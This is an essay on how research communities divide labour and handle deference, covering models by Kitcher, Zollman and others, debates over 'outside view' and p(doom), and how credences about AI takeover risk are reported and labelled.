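In one version of Kitcher's model, each extra researcher improves an approach's chance of success by less than the one before, and the chance never passes a ceiling. Suppose *n* researchers on approach A succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and *n* researchers on approach B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If the approaches succeed or fail independently, a field of ten researchers has these chances of solving the problem:

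| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 66% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 2 | 8 | 61% |
| 0 | 10 | 30% |

A tenth researcher on A adds about 0.06 percentage points, while the same person working alone on B adds about 6, even though B is only half as promising. Even the lopsided split in the fourth row does slightly better than putting everyone on A.

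Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two approaches can't both succeed. If their ceilings are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help, the best number to put on A out of *N* researchers is then

*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*).

In this example *k* is ln 2, so the formula gives 5.5, and putting either five or six people on A works equally well. Although A is twice as promising, it gets only half a researcher more than in an even split, because a few people are enough to bring either approach close to its ceiling.

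Kitcher then asked how a community might reach a good split without anyone directing it, and suggested that ambition could produce one. Suppose each approach that succeeds earns one prize, and everyone working on it is equally likely to win. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 6% chance of a prize, but someone who moved to B alone would have a 15% chance. People keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 70%, almost the best possible. This is better than Kitcher's high-minded chemists do, even though none of these researchers cares about the field's success.

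This can fail if an approach needs a critical mass. In another version of Kitcher's model, B achieves very little until several people work on it. With one plausible set of numbers, a researcher who switched from A to B alone would have less than a 5% chance of a prize and so would stay with A, while three who switched together would have about 8% each. Kitcher thought heads of laboratories could help, because they can take a whole team with them.

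Kitcher also separated *believing* a theory from *pursuing* it. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought science was better off for it, even if du Toit was unreasonable. But someone who shared the majority's doubts could have done the same work, if they cared about what geologists would eventually discover and not only about backing the likelier theory themselves. The chemists in Kitcher's story all agree about the odds, so his model supports varied work even when researchers share the same beliefs.

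### When shared results mislead everyone

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied groups that have to find this out from one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates his model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better, then applies Bayes' rule to their own results and those of the doctors they are in touch with.

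Only testing the new drug produces information, so a run of bad luck can persuade every doctor to abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would show their mistake. Zollman found that groups in which each doctor heard from only two others ended up with the better drug more often than groups in which every doctor heard from all the others, though they took longer. Misleading results reached only a few doctors at a time, so someone was usually still testing the new drug.

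Zollman used research on stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and by his account most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that they do, and won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine. Other scholars doubt that the 1954 study had such a large effect.

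Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with many more settings. In a group of ten doctors, limiting communication raised the success rate by less than two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and had no detectable effect if it worked at least 52.5% of the time. With 100 doctors and the drugs from Zollman's original model, fully connected groups succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Groups in which each doctor heard from two neighbours always succeeded, but took 1,977 rounds. Limiting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and very similar options.

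Alignment research has often looked like that, with few researchers and slow, ambiguous feedback. But Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than reducing communication, even in hard cases. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or everyone can agree on how much evidence they need before dropping it. Both remedies let people use all the data. The abstract of their 2016 preprint called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but they removed that phrase from the published abstract.

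Zollman's doctors also exchange results but not opinions, so an alignment researcher who reads every published experiment and still reports an independent impression isn't cutting off any information in Zollman's sense. Groups in his model benefit when somebody keeps testing the unpopular option, and he found that stubborn initial beliefs could achieve this too. Combining stubbornness with little communication worked badly, because disagreement is useful in these models only if it eventually ends, and many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

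### Mavericks on a landscape

In both models, researchers choose from a short list of known options. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled the search for new ones. Each point on a map represents a way of studying a topic, and its height represents how significant the findings would be. The map is mostly flat, with two hills. Simulated scientists start on the flat ground and can't see the hills from a distance.

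Some of the simulated scientists, the controls, ignored everyone else. Followers favoured approaches that others had already tried, and mavericks avoided them. Groups of followers did worse than the controls, while groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of followers and mavericks would be ideal in many fields.

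Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found mistakes in two of the three strategies. Controls were supposed to cross flat ground in a straight line, but in the code they stood still 98% of the time. Groups of ten controls took 6,075 steps on average to find both peaks. Alexander and colleagues also tried scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it, and these scientists took 249 steps. They had the advantage of sensing which way was up once they were on a hill, but that could hardly explain a 24-fold difference.

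In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) argues that the apparent finding that everyone should be a maverick results from implausible modelling choices. Her own landscape model shows that having both explorers and followers is beneficial, with one restriction. Alexander and colleagues are more sceptical. They found that on more complicated landscapes, learning from others and dividing labour help only in particular circumstances, which researchers may be unable to recognise.

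The case for mavericks is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2009. It also doesn't support ignoring colleagues, because Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks had to know which approaches others had tried in order to choose different ones.

### Keeping a view without believing it

*Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, uses "inclination" to mean the view that remains after someone has deferred. Suppose you work out a sum and get 3, but the answer key gives 4, and you still get 3 after checking your working three times. You should believe the answer is 4, but you remain inclined towards 3. An inclination in this sense is very close to an independent impression.

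The most surprising of the six roles concerns voting. Five players answer logic questions by majority vote. Violet is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. If Ash, one of the four, sees that Violet has reached the opposite answer, Ash should believe Violet. But the team is right about 93% of the time if all five vote for their own answers, and only 90% if everybody copies Violet.

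With exactly these numbers, one player could copy Violet without making the team worse. A second copier would give Violet control of three votes out of five, and the team's accuracy would drop to 90%. The argument also depends on Violet not being much more accurate than the others. If Violet were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, voting for their own answers would make the team right only 82% of the time, so they should all copy Violet. They should also copy Violet if Violet makes mistakes only on questions that are too hard for everyone.

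The same independence matters to anyone who combines several experts' opinions, which is another of the paper's roles. The rest have less to do with accuracy:

- Philosophers can sincerely defend a position that they would bet against, because so many of their colleagues reject it.
- Two people who disagree and then both settle on 50% still differ in what seems right to them, and one of them may have reasoned better.
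- Someone who accepts economists' word that trade deficits can be beneficial may be correct without understanding why. To understand it, they probably need to see for themselves how it could be true.
- Teachers can encourage students to think a question through and also to base their final opinion mostly on what experts believe.

In a related argument, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén claims that a consensus among experts is more informative to everyone else when the experts don't defer to one another. Suppose the experts in one field tend to follow each other, and reach a consensus on 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones. Their consensus has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If experts in another field judge for themselves and agree less often, on 50% of true theories and 5% of false ones, their consensus has a likelihood ratio of 10. Dellsén has also argued that disagreement among experts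 on some questions can be a reason to trust them where they agree, since it suggests that they don't agree automatically.

Outsiders do lose something in the second field, because its experts reach consensus on fewer of the true theories. *Six Roles for Inclination* lists Dellsén among philosophers who treat the social value of independent belief as a reason against deferring. It offers a compromise in which experts defer in what they believe but stay independent in what they are inclined to think. Surveying their inclinations would then give outsiders the benefit Dellsén describes, while the experts could still hold the more accurate belief.

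### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on decision theory as part of alignment, thinks deference has damaged the field. His *Dangers of deference* (September 2022) lists many ways in which relying on other people's opinions goes wrong, several of which concern action more than belief. He still accepts that people often know things others don't and that specialisation is valuable.

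Adopting a colleague's opinion doesn't give a researcher the reasoning behind it. Suppose a researcher takes up a project because a respected colleague thinks it is promising, and an early experiment fails. The colleague may know whether the failure is fatal, but the researcher can't tell. Benson-Tilsen adds that work chosen this way is discouraging, and that people who expect to defer anyway have less reason to look for new information. When many researchers defer, they also make correlated choices and leave worthwhile options unexplored. Benson-Tilsen recommends giving "substantial parliamentary decision-weight" to what people can see for themselves, while still allowing them to defer.

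His *The problem of graceful deference*, from November 2025, gives an example from his career. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he explained how it might help people understand and control the goals of AI systems. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics. He thinks many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a result the field put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build extremely capable AI.

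Benson-Tilsen thinks people can avoid such failures and still defer. "We just have to say that we're deferring", he writes, so that listeners can react to Yudkowsky's opinion and not to what looks like everyone's. He has the same complaint about forecasts of human-level AI within a decade, which he thought were overconfident and less widely held than they seemed. Fast progress since then counts against his doubts about the forecasts, but the forecasts could be right even if most people who repeat them are deferring.

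Admitting to deference wouldn't by itself change what people work on, though. If ten researchers all say that they chose approach A because Yudkowsky did, all ten still work on A, and the field still has a 60% chance of success when it could have 71%.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, raised a different objection in the comments. He thought that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements, such as the idea that a small team could win a race to build safe AI, had been obvious mistakes even at the time, and he had written against them then. Anyone planning to spend a career on AI risk, he argued, could have studied these questions first and formed their own view. Benson-Tilsen answered that even one of these questions could take a career, and that a newcomer can't start by mastering them all. He also said he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard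 to defer.

They disagreed less than it seemed, since both thought people had deferred too much. Dai's objection shows that although labels make it easier to find the person whose opinion everyone is repeating, somebody still has to check whether that person is right.

A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that people who want to make new discoveries can defer to others about what is worth investigating without deferring about what is true. If a trusted colleague is confident of something surprising, the researcher examines the same evidence and reaches their own conclusion. This takes more time than adopting the colleague's credence, so nobody can do it for every question.

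### Which credence should guide the choice?

Researchers are usually advised to choose projects by their all-things-considered credences, which can seem to lead them all to the same project. If a field's members share their evidence and weigh one another's views sensibly, they should end up with similar credences. If each then works on whatever looks most promising, they repeat the mistake of Kitcher's chemists. If they follow their independent impressions instead, their projects will be about as varied as their opinions. For example, if six favour A and four favour B, they will happen to reach the best split in the table.

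But an all-things-considered credence about an approach doesn't settle where to work. A researcher who believes that A has at most a 60% chance of success and B at most 30%, and who knows that nine others are working on A, should choose B, even if all ten agree on those odds. The researcher needs to know where the others are working, because if all ten noticed that B was neglected and switched on the same day, the field would be left with a 30% chance.

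Researchers can solve this by coordinating, either through a funder who sees the whole field or by talking to each other. Even choosing at random would work fairly well. If each of the ten independently chose A with a probability of 60%, the field's chance of success would average about 70%. So a field can get the benefits of dividing labour without people acting on beliefs they think are probably wrong.

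Following one's own impression can even be counterproductive. Suppose Alice thinks project X matters most but has the skills for Y, while Bob thinks Y matters most but has the skills for X. If they respect each other's judgement, both can prefer the result when Alice works on Y and Bob on X.

Some critics go further and say that all-things-considered credences are a bad guide to action in general. Suppose your model gives a plan a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. You trust your model and the experts equally, so you average the probabilities to get 50% and the payoffs to get $550, which makes the plan worth $275. But if you calculate the plan's value under each view first, you get $900 and $10, which average to $455.

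The second figure is correct, because a high chance of success and a large payoff go together. The first calculation throws that link away. This doesn't count against all-things-considered credences, however, since they give the same answer when applied to complete outcomes:

0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $455.

The example shows that it is better to give weight to whole models, each with its own probabilities and payoffs, and work out what each implies about the plan than to average each number separately. Splitting a budget between worldviews follows a similar idea. For a researcher, weighting models this way means that an unpopular project can be the right choice on all-things-considered grounds, even if it will probably fail, because success would be so valuable if the researcher's model is right.

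Researchers still have good reasons to give their own models extra weight when choosing what to work on. People usually do better work on a project whose purpose they understand, and they can change direction sensibly when something unexpected happens. An all-things-considered calculation can include both facts, but it is harder to include approaches that nobody has thought of yet. Kitcher's planner can assign people to A and B, but not to an approach nobody has proposed. Somebody first has to take a hunch seriously for long enough to turn it into an approach that others can assess.

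### When one person's error harms everyone

Dividing labour works in these examples because one success is enough. If nine approaches to detecting misalignment fail and the tenth works, everyone can use the tenth, and the failures have used up only time and money.

Other decisions have the opposite structure. Suppose ten companies have each built a similar AI system that is in fact dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent and each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one releases the system is

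1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If they released such systems only when most of the ten judged them safe, the chance would be about three in a million. It would be much higher if they all relied on the same flawed test, but the joint decision would usually still be better. A company that gave weight to the other nine's judgements would notice that it alone thought the system safe.

The players on Ash's team can safely vote for answers they don't believe because the team counts all five votes before acting. By contrast, when a company releases an AI model on its own judgement, that judgement alone in effect decides the outcome.

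The calculation with whole models supports the same warning. Suppose the experts in the earlier example think there is a 10% chance of gaining $100 and a 90% chance of losing $2,000. The plan's expected value is then −$1,790 under their model, and the average of that and your $900 is −$445. The plan is no longer worth pursuing, even though your own estimate hasn't changed.

Most alignment research is more like searching for a method than releasing a dangerous system. A theorist who spends five years on a mistaken idea about decision theory has mainly wasted their own time. But research and writing can also affect everyone. One commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* suspected that a main effect of Yudkowsky's warnings about AI had been to draw talented young people into building it. Benson-Tilsen thought this plausible, but asked who could have predicted it in 2006 or 2010. If nobody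 could, researchers deciding whether to follow their own models can't always tell in advance whether their mistakes will harm other people.

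## Dropping the term "outside view" and labelling credences, 2021 to 2026

Colleagues can catch some of these mistakes early, but only if they know whether a researcher is reporting their own reasoning or repeating someone else's. By 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo thought that "outside view", one of the field's favourite phrases, was making this harder to tell. In 2019, after studying the Good Judgment Project, he had urged people to use the outside view far more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) he asked them to stop using the term.

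Kokotajlo opened with a remark someone had made to him, that nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff, so people have to rely on outside views to understand it. He thought this was "exactly backwards". In its original sense, an outside view needs past cases, and there are no past takeoffs.

### Two lists

Working from memory of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call outside and inside views:

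| Called an outside view | Called an inside view |
|---|---|
| Forecasting from a reference class | Having a gears-level model |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for choosing that one |
| Deferring to a large group, such as the experts in a survey | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| Averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition ("foxy aggregation") | Having any model at all |
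| Correcting for a bias | Imagining the case in detail and trusting the resulting intuition |
| Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction (the "anti-weirdness heuristic") | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Calling something unlikely "on priors" | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines |

Cotra's model estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford that much computing power. Kokotajlo thought the model could be called an inside view compared with a forecast that only extrapolates economic growth, and an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

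Deference is on both lists too, so the phrase "inside view" no longer separates the kind of reasoning from whose judgement it is. Someone who hears "my inside view is 2035" can't tell whether the speaker worked out the date or got it from a friend.

Kokotajlo's more serious objection was that people used the term "outside view" to give weaker methods the good reputation of reference classes. When he asked people what they meant by "on the outside view", they sometimes cited a dataset and sometimes just a feeling that the idea was too strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

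One of his examples is bias correction. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 10 years, remembers that projects usually run late, and doubles the figure to 20. The doubling is a guess, and if the forecaster had instead remembered that people underestimate exponential growth, they might have halved the figure to 5. The thesis students in Buehler's study took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and applying that ratio would give 16 years. Theses are a poor comparison for AI, but a listener who knows the ratio came from them can object to it.

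The tournaments offered only limited support even for using real reference classes. Kokotajlo also criticised a common recipe in which forecasters take some outside views, add inside views if they consider themselves experts, and choose the weights by intuition. He had followed it himself, but said it was neither Tetlock's advice nor a lesson of the tournaments.

### Replacement terms and replies

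Kokotajlo thought each method was appropriate in some situations, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. Seven of his 14 replacement terms come from the first list. The others are "analogy" (for comparisons with cases too few or too loosely similar to form a reference class), "model", "subject matter expertise", "intuition", "wild guess", "independent impression" and "it seems to me".

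The last two remove an ambiguity in the term "independent impression". The researcher whose argument supported 90% at face value and 70% after correcting for past mistakes would use "it seems to me" for the 90% and "independent impression" for the 70%.

One commenter on *Taboo "Outside View"* agreed that people had overstated the strength of Hanson's growth modes by calling them an outside view. They fit Kokotajlo's "analogy" better because they include only three jumps. But the commenter kept using both "outside view" and "inside view", because the lists seemed to reflect a real difference. Most outside views involve looking for patterns, and most inside views involve looking for mechanisms. Neither is better in general, but knowing which kind of argument one is dealing with helps in judging what it can establish.

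A negative review of the post objected to banning the term "outside view". The reviewer found the distinction very useful and pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes dropping those words. On LessWrong, to *taboo* a word normally means to avoid it temporarily to work out what one means by it, but Kokotajlo had proposed avoiding this one permanently. The reviewer preferred advising people to consider whether a more specific term would do, and to ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo called this "very sensible" but stood by his stronger proposal. Both had only anecdotes about the taboo's effects. Some people had told Kokotajlo that it helped their conversations, while the reviewer remembered it doing harm.

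The distinction between patterns and mechanisms is real, and similar to the one between black-box evidence and gears-level models. It covers most items on the two lists, but not deference, which requires neither a pattern nor a mechanism. People can therefore keep using the loose terms "inside view" and "outside view" with little harm if they also say when they are deferring and use "reference class" only for sets of cases they could list.

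The phrase survived anyway. In January 2026 Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, answered a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger had divided the route to disaster into five steps and multiplied their probabilities:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%.

The blogger had defended this partly by saying that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. Harms objected that dividing a story into steps is already a kind of inside view, and that people who then pick a moderate-sounding number for each step can get almost any answer. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI each year sounds safe, but over a hundred years it implies a 63% chance of extinction. But five steps at 50% each come to about 3%. The blogger knew of this objection and said that each probability already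 assumed the earlier steps had gone badly. Those are the right probabilities to multiply, but this doesn't show where they came from. If the blogger had named a method for each step, Harms could have challenged it.

### Aird's four habits

Also in 2021, Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, set out some habits for using the two kinds of credence:

1. Keep track of your independent impressions separately from your all-things-considered beliefs.
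2. Feel free to report an impression even when people with more expertise disagree.
3. Make clear which of the two you are reporting.
4. Make decisions using the all-things-considered belief.

As an example, Aird gave his own impression that humanity might be more likely to end up in a permanent dystopia than to go extinct, and that researchers should give dystopias more attention. Few people who had studied such risks seemed to agree, so his all-things-considered view was closer to the majority's, and he used that view to choose his research. He still sometimes mentioned his impression, so that the community wouldn't become too uniform and overconfident.

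Aird said none of this was original, but he combined the habits, which depend on one another. Someone who follows the second without the third can do harm, because listeners may mistake an independent impression for considered advice. Following only the fourth will lead to sensible decisions but give colleagues nothing new to learn from.

### What to report, and to whom

Which credence to report depends on how the listener will use it. The table shows how the advice of Aird and several other writers applies in four settings.

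| Setting | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group discussion | Independent impression, before hearing the others | "I wrote down 80% before we started." |
| Survey | Both credences, and whom you defer to | "My own figure is 30%. I'd say 15% overall, mostly because of Cotra." |
| Advice to a policymaker | All-things-considered credence, then your own contribution | "Plan on 15%. That follows two published forecasts. I checked only the part about security." |
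| Public statement | Both, in one sentence, with the event and the date | "I'd put a takeover by 2030 at 40% on my own reasoning, or 15% allowing for colleagues who disagree." |

Aaron Gertler drafted a short guide for group discussions called *Share Impressions Before Credences* for *EA Concepts*, a set of introductory articles. In his example, Aaron and Max are equally good weather forecasters. Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60% and says so. Max had thought 80%, but averages the two figures and reports 70%. Aaron then averages 60% and 70% and gets 65%. Max's 70% was a sensible forecast, but half its weight came from Aaron's estimate, so Aaron has counted his own opinion three times as heavily as Max's. If Max had reported his original 80%, both would have reached 70%.

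Commenters agreed with the principle but said people rarely follow it. One suggested a stock phrase, such as "let's both give our impressions before we update". Writing the numbers down first, as Kahneman's curriculum team did, works even if people forget the phrase.

Rob Bensinger wanted people to share objections as freely as credences. He wrote *EA should blurt* in November 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. Bensinger thought members of the movement had become too reluctant to say "that doesn't make sense to me" about people they respected. He argued that people who keep quiet never find out whether their objections were right, and that the group loses the habit that produced its better ideas. He complained that on alignment, people were "herding together" and repeating one another's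 claims.

The first commenter to reply argued that most first objections are wrong and that somebody has usually considered them already. If everyone blurts, readers have to search through more noise, and people have less reason to share carefully checked work. The commenter added that an expert competitor, not someone asking naive questions, exposed FTX. Bensinger suggested that people state how sure they are at the top of a comment and let readers' votes sort the comments. His advice is easy to accept in a meeting of six, where a mistaken objection takes a minute, but the commenter's worry is more serious on a forum with thousands of readers.

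Another commenter thought that people kept quiet because a few funders controlled most of the money and disagreeing with them could be risky. Labelling credences doesn't remove that risk, so a group leader who wants honest impressions from people who depend on the leader's approval would do better to collect them anonymously.

A different problem with surveys is that many respondents have no view of their own. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. This would make people overconfident and lead groups of friends to agree on forecasts for no good reason.

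In a hypothetical survey, 100 people estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2035. Ten have studied the question. Two of them say 80% and eight say 30%, so their average is 40%. The other 90 adopt the best-known forecaster's estimate of 80%. The survey's average is then 76%, which looks like the judgement of 100 people. If the survey also asked people how they reached their answers, readers could see that those who had studied the question averaged 40%.

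Clarke, who also surveyed people about whom they defer to, gave three sample answers. One person spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions. Another deferred to Cotra because she seemed to have thought about the subject most. The third had no independent view and didn't know whom to defer to. If a survey required a number from everyone, readers couldn't tell that the third person had no view, or distinguish the first person's estimate from one based on years of work.

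A policymaker usually can't check the arguments but has to act, so the all-things-considered credence should come first. But if a minister consults five advisers, all five may be deferring to the same forecaster. Benson-Tilsen published *Tools for deferring gracefully* in November 2025 as a sequel to his essay on deference. He wrote it for a general reader, but its advice fits this case. He recommends saying where an opinion came from and separating out one's own contribution, however small. Someone might say that all the experts whose writing on AI makes sense to them think alignment is hard, but that they haven't tried it themselves. The listener then knows that the speaker has judged only which experts make sense.

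Benson-Tilsen also suggests arguing from weaker claims that one can defend without deferring. An adviser may have to defer on whether the risk of an AI takeover is 2% or 20%. If a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents is worthwhile at 2%, the adviser can argue for it without settling whether the risk is as high as 20%. This wouldn't work for a measure that is worthwhile only at 20%. Benson-Tilsen would then have the adviser name the person they are relying on, so that critics can take their objections to that person.

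Public statements need the most care because other people shorten them, as they did Hinton's answer. Putting both credences in one sentence makes it harder to quote one without the other, though an editor can still cut the sentence.

### The 2026 argument over p(doom)

Most people who quote a single probability of doom don't label it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such figures with those of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to show that about 36 of every 100 children died before six. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's sums. An earlier essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, criticized the term because it could refer to AI killing everyone within ten years, within 200 years, or soon after someone builds a superintelligence.

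In June 2026 a critic on LessWrong made a fuller case against p(doom), calling it a dumb meme. The critic had met people who expected AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) near zero because a few thousand people would survive. The critic's own figure was in one sense 100%, because they couldn't tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, but it was much lower when they allowed for their own ignorance. They thought 100% was the one to use in an average, but that either number was usually a distraction.

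The critic preferred to ask people what had changed their minds. In one example, a man starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, for no particular reason, then moves to 9 to 1 after learning of a promising alignment technique. Asked for his p(doom), he says 90%, which sounds alarming even though what he learned was good news, with a likelihood ratio of 11 in favour of survival. A listener who began at 50% would become more worried by deferring to him, but would drop to about 8% after asking about the technique and agreeing with his assessment of it. In 2009, Salamon and Rayhawk had recommended exchanging likelihood ratios for the same reason.

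A single number can also hide a condition. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will force AI companies to slow down, which would leave a 5% risk, and a 20% chance that they won't, which would mean a 60% risk. The overall figure is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

Someone else may think the risk is 16% whatever governments do. Both people report the same p(doom), but only the first has a strong reason to campaign for a slowdown. Harms had made a similar complaint in January about people whose p(doom) is low because "we might stop". One commenter on the June essay replied that hardly anyone can change the odds by much, so an unconditional figure is still meaningful. That is true for most people, but a head of government needs a separate figure for each policy option.

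*In partial defence of p(doom)* treats a person's p(doom) as a way to begin a conversation. If someone who builds AI at a leading company says less than 1%, they probably don't know the arguments, and the next step is to explain them. If they say 80%, it makes more sense to discuss what a person in their position should do. The essay concedes that the number is of little use between two well-informed people, and that the term encourages people to copy one another. Its author, who puts the risk at about 80%, doesn't recommend spreading the term.

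The host of a debate show about AI risk defended the question more strongly. By the host's account, more than a third of guests either gave a figure well outside 10 to 90% or wouldn't accept the question. In one policy debate, the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball said less than 0.1%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 9,000, and the host thought this gap explained most of their policy disagreement.

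The two sides mostly have different uses in mind. The kind of credence hardly matters to someone who wants to know roughly where a stranger stands. Hinton's "more than 50%" and his 10 to 20% would both have shown that he took the danger seriously. But the kind matters a great deal when people use someone else's credence to revise their own forecast, and an unlabelled p(doom) can easily mislead them.

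### What Christiano's "high risk" meant

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, gave three public lectures in Toronto that November. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and of meaningful risks within six to twelve months. Field gives a time frame but no probability, and doesn't explain what would count as a takeover or say whether Christiano had allowed for the views of people who disagree.

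In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes more of the first lecture. Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and an ordinary person or a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, which would lower the risk, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high.

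A week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave his figure of about 10% for the next year, and said the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. The figures are compatible because, although a constant risk of about 21% a year would reach 50% over three years, Christiano had told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay beyond the first year.

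Readers of these fuller accounts can identify the event, the period and the condition, but not whether the credence is an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, which made clear that the view wasn't the board's but didn't show whether other people's opinions had influenced it. Constantin reports him admitting that his view is not widely held, but the view he was defending in that passage was that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until their security is better. Even if he had meant his view of the risk, the admission wouldn't show whether he had already adjusted for the disagreement.

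The difference could be large. Suppose that Christiano, like Hinton, would treat his colleagues' doubts as evidence against a takeover, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If his 50% was an independent impression, his all-things-considered credence would be 20%. If the 50% already allowed for their doubts, his independent impression would have been 80%.

Other people soon shortened the statement. In the subtitle of Wells's article, a leading researcher says that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if people press ahead as fast as they can. That version keeps the condition but omits the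 three years, and "disastrously" is vaguer than Christiano's definition of a takeover.

Patel asked Christiano where he would place the risk, but not whether his answer allowed for the views of people who disagree. Listeners therefore did not know whether they were hearing his independent impression or his all-things-considered credence.

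## Whether an impression can be kept free of what others said

If Patel had asked Christiano whether he was giving his independent impression or his all-things-considered credence, the answer would have helped only if Christiano could tell them apart. That can be difficult even for people who try. In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to rank the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Respondents could name themselves, meaning that they relied on their own independent impression.

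The 91 respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest. Giving more points to first choices than to third changed the order but not the overall pattern. Clarke also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one group, because their views rest on similar assumptions. A respondent who named all three may therefore have had little more than one source.

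Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent even the forums' own users. One commenter suspected that people with a view of their own were more likely to answer, because having one is "cool" in that community. Another thought a better title would be "Who do people claim to defer to?" The survey asked for a ranking without weights, so a first choice might have accounted for nearly all of someone's opinion or only a third of it.

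Clarke acknowledged that the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague. It isn't clear how much effort someone must put into examining an assumption before their view of it counts as their own, and respondents may have drawn the line in different places.

One respondent's later comment shows how easily other people's views can shape an impression. They thought they had probably claimed an inside view on the form, though they couldn't remember. Looking back, they thought they had instead had some confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had shaped what the respondent took to be their own view. They would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

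### How other people's opinions get in

Other people's views can enter an impression through its premises. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will have enough computing power for human-level AI by 2035, and an 80% chance that they will succeed if they do. Multiplying these gives 40%. A colleague uses 50% and 60% and gets 30%. Each estimated the second number independently, but both took the 50% from Cotra. If it should have been 20%, the correct forecasts are 16% and 12%, so both forecasts are far too high for the same reason. Their disagreement about the second number makes the forecasts look more independent than they are.

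Other people also influence which arguments a researcher hears. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that people who think they are responding to technical reasons may be using those reasons as an excuse to defer to whoever gave them. The commenter also said that arguments pass through strong filters before they reach anyone. Clarke replied that accepting a good argument isn't deference, which is true but doesn't address how filtering affects the arguments people hear.

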